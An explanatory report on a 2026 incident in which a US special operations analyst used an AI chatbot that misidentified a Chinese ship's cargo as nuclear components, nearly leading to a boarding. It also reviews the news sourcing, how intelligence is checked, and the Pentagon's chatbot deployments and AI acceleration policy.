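# How a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in a US military intelligence report (2026)

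## The command, the ship and the intelligence an analyst works from

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had used an AI chatbot to help produce it, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The story became public on September 18, 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), based on accounts from four unnamed people familiar with the episode. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship,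 CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), on the shipping news site gCaptain.

### A Pacific headquarters and a ship in the Middle East

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command Pacific (SOCPAC), according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), a summary of the CNN report. SOCPAC is the headquarters for American special operations in the Indo-Pacific, which include raids, reconnaissance, training foreign troops and other work assigned to small, specially selected units. It is based at Camp H.M. Smith in Hawaii, above Pearl Harbor.

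SOCPAC answers to two commands. Its official page describes it as a "sub-unified command" of US Special Operations Command, which trains and equips special operations forces for the whole military. An archived page from 2017, SOCPAC's *Theater Special Operations Command*, places it under the operational control of the regional command for the Pacific, whose commander decides what it does from day to day. That regional command was still called US Indo-Pacific Command in the spring of 2026. It went back to its older name, US Pacific Command, on June 16, the day it announced the change (U.S. Pacific Command, 2026). The borders of its area did not change (Breaking Defense, *Goodbye INDOPACOM*, 2026).

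Those borders make the story odd. The Pacific command's area runs from the waters off the American west coast to the western border of India and includes 38 nations, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Headquarters, United States Indo-Pacific Command*. West of that line is the area of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which was established in 1983 and has authority over American forces in the Middle East, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Central Command*. The Middle East Institute's *US CENTCOM Backgrounder 2026* (2026) lists its 21 countries, which stretch from Egypt to Kazakhstan and Pakistan and include Iran and all the Arab states of the Gulf. CENTCOM also has its own special operations headquarters, the regional counterpart to SOCPAC. A Chinese ship in the Middle East was therefore CENTCOM's responsibility, and CENTCOM would ordinarily have ordered any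 boarding there.

Nobody has publicly explained why a Pacific command's intelligence concerned that ship, but there are possible innocent reasons, all of them guesses. A ship that loads in a Chinese port spends the first part of its voyage in the Pacific command's area, and an analyst in Hawaii might have kept following it. China is also the Pacific command's main concern, wherever Chinese ships are. And SOCPAC's parent, US Special Operations Command, has coordinated the whole military's planning against weapons of mass destruction since 2017, so a suspected nuclear cargo could have reached SOCPAC's staff by that route. An analyst working outside the headquarters' usual area may have had fewer colleagues at hand who knew what ordinary trade with the Gulf looks like, which could have contributed to the error, though that is also a guess.

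### The war with Iran

The American attack on Iran began over a weekend, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) described it as a major air attack. By Tuesday, March 3, 2026, fighters were taking off from the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in support of what the military named Operation Epic Fury, according to a Navy photograph caption in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so the war began no later than the weekend of February 28. The false report came in the following weeks, but its exact date is less clear. CNN's account dates it to "this spring", and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* places it at the height of the conflict.

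The war grew out of a dispute over Iran's nuclear program that had lasted more than twenty years. Iran enriches uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A few percent is enough for most power reactors, a bomb usually takes around 90 percent, and the same gas centrifuges can produce either. Iran has always said its program is civilian, but the United States, Israel and several European governments have long suspected otherwise. A 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 percent in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and from 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 percent. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In September 2025, the United Nations sanctions that the agreement had lifted came back into force over the objections of China and Russia, which regard their return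 as void. Those sanctions forbid the supply of many nuclear-related goods to Iran.

An analyst in the spring of 2026 thus had good reason to be interested in a Chinese cargo in those waters. Iran's enrichment plants were in ruins, and it might well have been trying to buy replacements. However, nothing published establishes that the suspect cargo was meant for Iran. An AFP report in The Straits Times noted that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. The connection to Iran is an inference from the setting, and a wartime reader of the original report would probably have made it at once.

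At the same time, American forces were watching merchant traffic in the region. The amphibious assault ship USS Tripoli was in the area of the Fifth Fleet, CENTCOM's naval arm, "to support maritime security in the Middle East", according to a Navy caption dated May 3, 2026, and reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Ships of this class carry Marines and the aircraft to move them, which is much of what a boarding requires.

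In peacetime, a warship on the high seas generally needs the consent of the country whose flag a foreign merchant ship flies before boarding it, with narrow exceptions such as piracy. In war, a belligerent may stop and search neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are carrying contraband to the enemy. None of the news accounts identifies the legal basis for the planned boarding. If it was the wartime rule, the reasonable grounds would have come from intelligence about the cargo, and the case for stopping the ship would have depended on how reliably that intelligence identified the goods.

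### What a manifest shows

Schuler described the intelligence that the analyst gave the chatbot as "related to the vessel's manifest". A manifest is the carrier's list of the goods aboard a ship. For each consignment, it typically lists the shipper, the consignee (the party who is to receive the goods), the ports of loading and discharge, the container numbers, the number of packages, the weight, a short description of the contents and often a customs code. The carrier copies the description from the shipper's paperwork, usually without having opened the containers, and shipping documents commonly protect the carrier with the phrase "said to contain".

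Such a line seldom includes a part's model number, material or performance. The consignee may be a forwarding agent who will pass the goods to somebody else, in which case the line does not name the final user.

These gaps matter most for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinates controls on nuclear exports, keeps a list of these goods that defines each item by numerical specifications. One example is the frequency changer, which converts electric power from one frequency to another and so controls the speed of a motor. Factories use frequency changers to run pumps, fans and machine tools, and centrifuges need them because the rotors must spin very fast and very steadily. The list covers a frequency changer if it delivers at least 40 volt-amperes in several phases, operates at 600 hertz or more, and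 holds its frequency to better than 0.2 percent. A manifest might describe the same device as "electrical converters" and add the customs code 8504.40, which covers static converters in general, including phone chargers and laptop power supplies.

An analyst with only that line cannot tell whether the crate holds a controlled item. Even if a technical data sheet showed that the device met all three thresholds, its purpose would still be uncertain, because some high-speed industrial spindles need a similar drive. To establish that a device that could be used in a centrifuge is part of a weapons program, the analyst needs to know who ordered it, what else that buyer has been acquiring, and whether the stated end user exists and has a use for it. If that evidence is unavailable, someone has to open the crate and inspect the contents.

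A harmless description on a manifest does not prove that a cargo is harmless, because a smuggler can write "pump parts" on anything. Analysts are therefore right to look beyond the manifest. But legitimate shipments of converters, valves and pumps vastly outnumber illicit ones. If the only evidence is a description that would fit either, the cargo is far more likely to be legitimate, even on a Chinese ship during a war with Iran.

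### From an intercept to a commander

The case involves signals intelligence and open-source intelligence. Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals, such as phone calls, emails or radar emissions. It is nearly always classified, because targets who learn of the interception will change their habits. Open-source intelligence comes from material that is public or can be bought, such as trade records, company registers, news, and the position reports that merchant ships broadcast by radio. An intercept can reveal something that no public record contains, but it is often a fragment, such as half of a conversation between people who have no need to explain the context to each other. Open sources provide context, but they also contain a lot of irrelevant or unreliable material.

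Suppose, as an invented example, that an American agency intercepts an email in which a shipping clerk in China sends a colleague part of a manifest. Normally, software and linguists first turn the message into readable English. A specialist then writes up what it contained, with some indication of how the agency got it, and a reviewer checks that the write-up matches the original. This first check covers only whether the email contained those words, not whether they are true.

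The item now goes to an analyst, perhaps at a headquarters like SOCPAC, who has to work out what it means. He looks up the companies, traces the ship's earlier voyages and searches for other reporting on the same buyer. If the goods are technical, he asks someone who knows them, because few intelligence analysts can judge a vacuum valve from its description. He compares the sources and looks for an ordinary explanation before settling on an alarming one. His draft should separate what the intercept contained from what he concludes from it, and should state how confident he is. A colleague or supervisor usually reads the draft before release and asks where each statement comes from.

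The headquarters sends out an intelligence report, a document in a standard format that gives military and civilian users information or an assessment. Because the format is standard, a reader who gets dozens of reports a day knows where to find the date, the classification, the description of the sources and the main point. Other headquarters receive the report over classified networks, and an intelligence staff at each one decides whether to bring it to the commander. That staff has the next chance to object, by asking the originator for the underlying material or another agency for a second opinion. If the commander wants to act, planners and military lawyers review the grounds again. For something as grave as boarding a Chinese ship, one would expect several people to ask to see the evidence.

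Each of these readers sees less of the original material than the one before. The analyst can open the intercept, but the commander's staff normally sees only a paragraph about it. The staff rely on others having done the earlier checks, and a finished report looks much the same whether they did or not. In the ship case, by Schuler's account, the analyst used AI a second time to put the chatbot's findings into the standard format, and officials went back to the underlying intelligence only when aircraft were already in the air.

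### What a chatbot adds to this work

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a statistical system that developers fit to an enormous quantity of text until it can compute which words are likely to come next in any passage. The model generates an answer by repeating this computation. A model on its own has no access to last week's intercepts, so engineers connect it to document stores. When a user types a question, a search program finds passages in the store that seem relevant, and the model generates an answer from the question and those passages. The store can be the public web, an office's files or a classified database, and one chatbot can use several at once. Companies were offering intelligence agencies related AI search tools well before the war; Fortune (2024) described one, from Primer AI, that searched social media and other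 public sources in 100 languages. The chatbot in the ship case reportedly combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence. Such chatbots answer in continuous prose, sometimes with references to the source documents. A sentence that restates an intercept can look exactly like one that the model generated because such words often go together, and the analyst can tell them apart only by reading the documents.

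## What the news reports and official statements establish

Almost all public information about how the analyst used the chatbot comes from the CNN article by Lillis and Cohen. Many outlets retold it over the following days. A few added something, usually a comment from an official or a note that an official had not responded. The others relied entirely on CNN, so they do not independently confirm its account, and several changed details.

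### From the manifest to the finished report

The analyst began with intelligence from SOCPAC about the ship's manifest. Nobody has described this intelligence, which might have been a copy of the whole manifest, a single line from it, or an intercepted conversation about the cargo. The analyst could have looked up the shipper and the consignee if they had the full manifest, but a conversation might have given them nothing to look up.

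The analyst gave this material to a chatbot and asked about it. The question has not been made public, and its wording could matter a good deal. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps. If the analyst asked what the goods were, "parts for a nuclear weapons program" would be a wrong answer. If the analyst asked whether such goods could be used in a nuclear weapons program, "yes" would be correct, as it would be for many dual-use goods, and the mistake would be treating a possible use as the actual one. CNN reported that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying", which fits the first case better. The quotation is taken from Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), a post on a technology news site that reproduces several paragraphs of the CNN article.

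The classified signals intelligence that the chatbot combined with open sources came from government databases, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed retelling on an Israeli news site. Public chatbots have no authorized access to those databases, so the analyst was probably using one that ran on a classified network. The analyst could instead have pasted secret intercepts into a public chatbot, but that would be a serious security breach, and none of the accounts suggests one.

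CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one the government had developed. The two can overlap, because a company's model can run inside a government network. Ynet relays a former senior US official's remark that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

The chatbot produced the false identification from this mixture of sources. The accounts do not describe its answer, which may or may not have cited documents and may have included a "possibly" or a warning to check. It is also unclear whether any document in the databases linked the goods to a weapons program. If one wrongly did, the chatbot could have accurately reproduced that document's error.

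For the write-up, according to Schuler, the analyst turned to AI a second time and had it put the chatbot's findings into the usual format for such reports. The report then went out. Nobody has said whether this was the same chatbot. The error seems to have been in the findings already, but the rewriting could have made it harder to see, for example by dropping the "possibly" if the first answer called the goods "possibly consistent with" centrifuge parts. This is a guess, but an investigator could check it by comparing the two texts.

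The accounts also do not mention whether a colleague or supervisor read the draft before its release, as one normally would. The Maritime Executive wrote that the analyst did not detect the mistake, which is almost certainly right, since the alternative is that the analyst knowingly sent out a false report.

### The planned boarding and the discovery

The report's readers reacted quickly. All four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. The accounts do not identify the aircraft, the unit that would have boarded or the commander who would have given the final order. According to The Maritime Executive, officials halted the operation before anything happened on the water.

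Just before the operation was due to begin, officials "dug deeper" into the report, according to the CNN passage that Slashdot quoted. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The officials had evidently not known about the AI until then. The report may not have mentioned it, or intelligence staffs may have left out the mention when they summarized the report for their commanders.

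Nobody has explained how the officials established that the identification was wrong. Schuler wrote that they took a closer look at the "underlying intelligence", which suggests that they compared the report with the material on the manifest. If that was enough, the check may have taken only a few minutes, and any earlier reader with the same access could have done it. But a single analyst in wartime might not have managed the check if it required consulting another agency or tracing the company that shipped the goods.

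The published accounts don't establish what prompted the check. The military may require a final review of the evidence before an operation of this kind, and that review may have caught the error. In that case a safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late. Alternatively, an officer may have happened to find the report odd and asked about it without being required to.

CNN could not identify the cargo or determine whether it posed any threat, according to Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, a summary in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News. Yet one of CNN's sources called the intelligence report "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the officials knew what the cargo was but CNN's sources could not or would not pass it on. They could also both be true if the officials found only that nothing in the intelligence supported the claim about nuclear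 components. That would have been reason enough to call off a boarding, but it would not have shown that the cargo was harmless.

The source's phrase suggests the first possibility. But it comes from one person, and "entirely" was probably imprecise, since the report presumably had the ship's existence and nationality right. None of the accounts mentions an inspection of the ship. The safest conclusion is that officials with access to the evidence no longer believed the claim about nuclear components.

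### How many people stand behind each claim

The details about the boarding party and the aircraft come from three people. One described both, one only the boarding party, and one only the aircraft. This count assumes that "another source" in CNN's sentence about the aircraft means one of the original four sources, which is the natural reading.

Several retellings misreported CNN's sourcing. Ynet attributed both details to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post and Menon attributed the aircraft to the two sources who had not described the boarding party, which makes it seem that a different pair of sources supports each detail. In CNN's version, one person was a source for both details. If that person was mistaken, each detail would have only one other source.

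In the passage that Slashdot quoted, CNN gives the number of sources for the plan, the boarding party and the aircraft, but not for the central claim about the officials' discovery of the AI and the misidentification. The summaries also don't give the number of sources for the steps by which the analyst used the chatbot. All four sources may have described those steps, or only one. The military's plan to intercept a ship is therefore the best-attested part of the story, and the explanation of the error has less visible support.

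The sources' independence is also uncertain. CNN described them as "familiar with the episode", which could mean someone who was present or someone who later read a memo about it. Four people who attended the same briefing would in effect be one source. A person who knew the military side well, such as a planner for the boarding, might have only a rough idea of what a chatbot does or how the analyst had used it.

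On the other hand, the account is specific. It includes the second use of AI to format the report, a detail that someone making up the story would have had little reason to add. No official has denied the account in the published responses. It seems reasonable to accept that an analyst used a chatbot, a false report went out, forces prepared to board a ship, and officials stopped them. The details of how the chatbot arrived at its answer are less certain.

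The phrase "almost started a war" also comes from one source, the same one who called the report entirely false. CNN itself said only that an American operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked escalating into an armed conflict. The Maritime Executive wrote that the boarding, if it had gone ahead, would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. That is easier to defend than a prediction of war, which would have required further decisions in both Washington and Beijing.

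According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Sommer (2026), a social media post that reproduces a newsletter by the commentator Aaron Parnas, attributes a similar statement to one source, who was speaking of the intelligence community as a whole. Neither account gives an example or a number. To tell whether the ship case was a rare accident or a common error that went unusually far, we would also need to know how often analysts use chatbots and how often the answers are wrong.

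### Where the analyst worked

Raw Story placed the analyst at SOCPAC, but CNN's wording is less specific. The CNN passage that Slashdot quoted attributes the report to "a special operations command analyst", in lowercase and with no location. CNN mentions SOCPAC separately, as the origin of the intelligence about the manifest.

The retellings handled this differently. Menon was the clearest, placing the analyst at US Special Operations Command, SOCPAC's parent, and attributing the original intelligence to SOCPAC. Ynet did much the same. *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), from the Spanish news agency Europa Press, was as vague as the original. It placed the analyst at "a" special operations command, which could mean SOCPAC itself, its parent or one of its sister headquarters, including the one that serves CENTCOM.

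It is unclear whether the analyst worked at SOCPAC or SOCPAC only supplied the intelligence. If the analyst had worked there, CNN would probably have written "an analyst at SOCPAC" and would have had little need to add that the intelligence originated there. CNN did ask SOCPAC for comment, as it obviously would if the analyst worked there, but asking would also make sense if SOCPAC had only supplied the intelligence, so the request is weak evidence.

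*Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, quotes a letter from three US senators that refers to "disseminated intelligence by U.S. Special Operations Command Pacific" (SOCPAC). This wording suggests that SOCPAC sent out the false report and so probably employed the analyst. However, the letter cites "a public report" for the episode, presumably CNN's article, and the senators may simply have read that article the way Raw Story did.

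Where the analyst worked matters for two reasons. US Special Operations Command and CENTCOM both have their headquarters at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida. If the analyst worked in Tampa, that would mostly explain why a Pacific headquarters was involved in a report on a ship in the Middle East, because SOCPAC would have supplied only a fragment and someone at a command with worldwide responsibilities would have written the report. The analyst would also have been further from the people who first handled the intelligence. An analyst at SOCPAC could perhaps have asked them in person what the fragment was.

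### What the retellings changed

Some of the changes affect who made the mistake and who found it. The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations command analyst found that AI had generated the report. In CNN's version, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found out that AI was involved. This matters because an analyst catching the error would be evidence that checking by the author works, and CNN's account contains no such evidence. The incident happened in the spring, but the Jerusalem Post wrote that it occurred while President Trump was awaiting a visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping, on September 24, which is when the news came out.

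According to the summary line on the AFP story in The Straits Times, the analyst misidentified the cargo, but according to the story itself, the chatbot did. The summary line is defensible as a statement about responsibility, since a person chose to send the report, but it differs from CNN's account of where the false identification came from.

The financial blog ZeroHedge reported that the ship was bound for Iran, but CNN did not give that destination. An Iranian destination would have strengthened the legal case for a wartime search.

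CNN described a plan to intercept and board the ship, but other writers exaggerated it. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026), published on the technology site Engadget, said the United States nearly attacked the ship, and the newsletter in Sommer's post called the operation a military strike. A boarding party might have to use force, but its aim is to take control of a ship and inspect the cargo, and a strike would have destroyed the evidence. The newsletter also said officials realized that the report was "entirely false", but CNN attributed that judgment to one anonymous source.

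The Maritime Executive added that the ship continued on its commercial voyage. The trade magazine gave no source for this, though it may be a reasonable guess, since nobody boarded the ship.

The most common change is the word "hallucination", which usually means a plausible but false statement by a language model that its sources do not support. The Maritime Executive used the word in its own voice and wrote that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". The Argentine newspaper Perfil used the Spanish equivalent in the headline of *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026). The senators wrote more cautiously of a "potential AI-hallucination". The newsletter in Sommer's post uses the word without quotation marks while paraphrasing one of CNN's sources, so the word may be the newsletter's own. In the passages that Slashdot quoted, CNN says only that the chatbot "inaccurately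 identified" the material.

A chatbot can misidentify a cargo without hallucinating in this sense. It may accurately restate a source that is wrong, such as a trade database that lists the wrong goods or an old intelligence report that wrongly tied the buyer to a weapons program. The manifest may also describe the cargo so vaguely that a human expert would have got it wrong too. Finding out which happened would require comparing the chatbot's answer with the documents it retrieved. Officials may have done this, but none of the accounts reports the result. "Misidentification" is therefore the better word, because it doesn't imply a particular cause.

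### What the Pentagon, the commands and Beijing said

SOCPAC and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN before publication, according to Schuler. Within hours, a Pentagon official gave a statement to Europa Press, which published it in Spanish. The official said that the US military monitors and assesses hundreds of potential threats around the world every day. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports, alleged operational plans or ongoing analysis, citing operational security and internal policy. The official added that the Pentagon remained committed to the "rigorous verification" of all intelligence and to the responsible integration of new technologies.

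In the statement, the official neither confirmed nor denied anything about the ship. The official promised rigorous verification as a general policy but did not say whether anyone had verified this report before it went out, or at what stage.

SOCPAC had also not given Europa Press a statement when the agency published its story early on September 19, Madrid time. CENTCOM did not immediately respond to AFP, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times.

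Defense officials routinely decline to discuss intelligence, so this reticence is weak evidence that the story is true. It may be slightly stronger than usual here, because the administration had good reason to deny the story outright if it could. On the day the article appeared, President Trump announced that he was barring journalists from CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House, and he accused the media of reporting "fiction and lies" in a message that Europa Press quoted.

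Trump did not mention the ship, and Europa Press noted that he did not indicate whether the article had played a part in the ban. The CNN anchor Jake Tapper hinted at a connection, but he was speculating about a dispute involving his own employer. He shared the ban and the network's story together and wrote that he was unsure "which of these news stories so distressed the president", according to Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026), a collection of social media reactions.

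The same collection includes a more substantive comment from Patty Nieberg, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose. She blamed the danger on people who are "too lazy to check" what an algorithm has made up. The analyst sent out a false statement, so any check that took place failed, but laziness is only one possible reason. The analyst may have been short of time, lacked access to the documents behind the chatbot's answer, or misread them. Neither Nieberg nor the other people Raw Story quoted offered new facts about the case.

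As of September 19, China's government had not commented on the story or said whether it had known of the American plans, according to Europa Press. Xi was due to visit Washington five days later, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the two leaders expected to discuss AI. With the visit so close, both governments may have seen little to gain from a public quarrel over a boarding that had not happened, but this is a guess.

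### The senators' letter

Three senior Democratic senators called for an investigation within about a day. They were Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, who holds the same position on the Armed Services Committee; and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defense spending subcommittee. They wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* (Kalaycı, 2026), on a Turkish news site, reported the call on the evening of September 19.

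According to IANS, the senators asked Hegseth and Clayton to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the reported failures. An inspector general is a watchdog inside a government department, with its own staff and the power to demand the department's records. The newsletter in Sommer's post adds that the senators wanted the investigation to start immediately and cover any similar incidents not yet public. Their broader complaint, as Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* summarized it, was that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of effective governance.

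The letter paired the ship incident with an American strike in Minab, Iran, for which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The newsletter describes it as a February strike on a school that killed nearly 200 people. As publicly described, the two cases involve different faults, since nobody has said that the information about the ship was out of date. In both cases, people acted, or nearly acted, on a machine's output that better checking might have corrected.

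The letter adds very little about how the false report arose. IANS noted that the senators gave no further operational details and that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. Warner's committee oversees the intelligence agencies and can receive classified briefings, yet the letter relies on press reports. Perhaps nobody had briefed him on the ship, or perhaps somebody had and he could not mention the briefing in a public letter.

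Perfil's summary of the case on October 8, almost three weeks later, still mentions only the senators' demand for an investigation. The senators were in the minority party, which can ask for an inquiry but ordinarily cannot issue subpoenas by itself. An inspector general could open an inquiry without waiting for Congress.

### What remains unknown

The gaps in the public account are large, and some of them bear directly on the cause of the error.

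- The ship has no name in any of the accounts, and "Chinese" could mean that it flew China's flag or that a Chinese company owned or operated it. Many Chinese-owned ships fly the flags of other countries, such as Panama or Liberia, and in that case the consent for a peacetime boarding would not have been China's to give.
- The date is uncertain to within weeks. An exact date would show how long the report circulated before anybody questioned it, and perhaps what else the analyst and the commanders were dealing with that day.
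- Nobody has published the real cargo, its shipper, its buyer or its destination. If the goods were rice, the chatbot's error was a wild one. If they were high-speed frequency changers, it was close to a mistake that a human analyst might have made.
- The chatbot is unidentified, and so is the language model behind it. It is also unclear whether the analyst had permission to use it for this purpose.
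- The analyst's question and the chatbot's full answer are missing, along with the documents that the chatbot retrieved. With these three things, an investigator could probably determine whether the model made up the nuclear connection, took it from a faulty source or followed a suggestion in the question. Many chatbot systems keep such records, but nobody has said whether this one did.
- The text of the intelligence report is secret. It may have presented the nuclear components as a fact or as a possibility, and it may or may not have separated what the intercepts contained from what the chatbot concluded.
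- It is unclear who reviewed the report before release, which headquarters acted on it, and who finally questioned it.
- No account says whether the originating command formally withdrew the report afterwards. It had circulated widely, so copies or summaries may have stayed in databases where other analysts, or other chatbots, could find them.
- Nobody has said whether the analyst or a supervisor faced discipline, or whether any command changed its rules because of the episode.

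## The chatbots and checking rules in the US military

By the spring of 2026 the Pentagon had given its whole workforce an official chatbot and urged everyone to use it daily. It was probably not the chatbot used in the ship case, because it was not approved for classified material. The tools on the secret networks are harder to trace. Several sets of rules covered the analyst's work, but most predate chatbots or leave the details to each command.

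### GenAI.mil

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened the website GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025. For months after the launch, its only chatbot was Gemini for Government, a version of Google's Gemini. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the chatbot could search documents and check its answers against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". The release gave no figures to support this claim. It also promised free training.

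Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the site in a memo the same day. He suggested using it to write documents and conduct research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). He also wanted people to start at once. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day", he wrote in a message (quoted in Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

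The site is approved only up to Impact Level 5 on the Pentagon's scale for how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government does not want to publish, such as personnel files or maintenance records. Level 6 covers secret data. The levels concern protection against spies and leaks, so a high rating is not evidence that a chatbot's answers are accurate.

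GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months, according to Chomsky in *U.S. Department of War's GenAI.mil reaches one million users*. A summary of official statements by Fudan University (2026) puts the number at over 1.3 million after five months, roughly when the false report circulated. By the end of August, it was 1.7 million out of more than three million personnel, according to MeriTalk. These totals include people who used the site only once. Still, an analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 was doing something that a large share of colleagues had at least tried and that the defense secretary had asked for.

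Other models arrived later than planned. Pentagon leaders had promised Elon Musk's Grok for "early 2026", according to an article carried by JTNC, a military networking center. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join too. Both went live only on August 31, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune, so GenAI.mil users had only Gemini in the spring.

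### Chatbots on the secret networks

GenAI.mil is unlikely to have been the chatbot in the ship case, because that chatbot reportedly drew on classified signals intelligence, which GenAI.mil could not lawfully hold. The analyst also used AI to format the report. A report based on secret intercepts is normally secret itself, so that step would have required a classified tool too. This is an inference from the published account, and it assumes that the analyst followed the security rules.

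Anthropic's Claude was the best-documented chatbot on classified networks at the time. It was already used there as part of Maven, a set of tools from the software company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with the company and turned to OpenAI. President Trump declared that the whole government would stop using Anthropic's tools. Within hours, American forces attacked Iran with the help of those tools, according to The Wall Street Journal. The National Security Agency, which collects much of the country's signals intelligence, was reportedly using a newer Anthropic model in May despite the ban.

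None of this links Claude to the report on the ship's cargo, and no account names the chatbot involved. Claude is well known to have been on the secret networks partly because the dispute over it was so public. Other tools may have been running there with less attention.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Level 6 and at Level 7, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, described ChatGPT and the others as replacements for Claude. But the announcement didn't specify when any of the models would be available, and some companies were still settling the details. If the false report dates from March or April, it was written before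 these deals, but a report from late May or June could have involved one of the new models.

Some companies had been selling chatbots for classified work for years. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, though the product still needed approval (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). Scale AI marketed a chatbot called Donovan that customers could adapt to classified data. In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentioned plans to use Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

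The government also builds its own chatbots. The best-known is the CIA's Osiris, which thousands of analysts across the intelligence agencies were using by 2024. It used several commercial models to summarize open-source material and answer questions about it. The CIA would not name the models' makers, and its technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, declined to tell Bajak whether the agency was using such models for anything major on classified networks.

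Osiris is consistent with the former official's remark that internal tools can be much like commercial ones, so it may not matter much who made the chatbot, a question CNN left open.

If the chatbot with access to secret intercepts was a company's product on a classified network, or one that an agency had built, then somebody in government had approved it to run there and somebody had connected it to the databases. Officials would be responsible for that decision. This approval, called an authorization to operate, mainly covers security and would not mean that anyone had tested whether the chatbot could identify dual-use goods. It is much less likely that the analyst pasted intercepts into a public chatbot, in which case nobody would have approved its use.

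Classified networks are generally cut off from the public internet, so a chatbot there usually cannot check an answer against Google Search, as Gemini can on GenAI.mil. For open-source information, it depends on whatever trade records and company data somebody has copied onto the network. If the copies available to this chatbot were old or incomplete, it would have had little evidence that a Chinese exporter was, for instance, an ordinary maker of water pumps.

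The model may also have been old. In January, Hegseth complained that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", which suggests that parts of it were using such models. The Maritime Executive said older, cheaper chatbots produce more false results, but a new model can also misread a vague line on a manifest.

### The Acceleration Strategy

Hegseth made that complaint in the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, a six-page memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the heads of defense agencies and the commanders of the combatant commands, which include US Special Operations Command. The analyst's top commander was among the recipients, wherever the analyst worked.

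The memo's aim is an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". Its seven main projects include a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it, software agents that support decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and a faster route from technical intelligence to new American weapons. The sixth project, GenAI.mil, is meant to give leading models to all three million of the department's civilian and military staff, "at all classification levels". Official articles about the site still gave its limit as Level 5 at the end of August, so access at all levels was still only planned.

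The memo gave each combatant command 30 days to name an official in charge of integrating AI and to pick at least three projects of its own. New models were to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth also ordered the department to open up its data, including intelligence data, and any office that refused a request from the chief AI office had to justify the refusal within seven days. A chatbot that can search secret intercepts is the kind of tool this order encourages. Nobody has reported whether the order was connected to the chatbot in the ship case, which may have had its access long before.

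In the memo, Hegseth treats testing mostly as an obstacle. He wrote that the department must "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, authorizations to operate, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. He may have meant to speed up slow testing offices rather than skip the tests, but he also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement not in a statute. And he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what its users intend.

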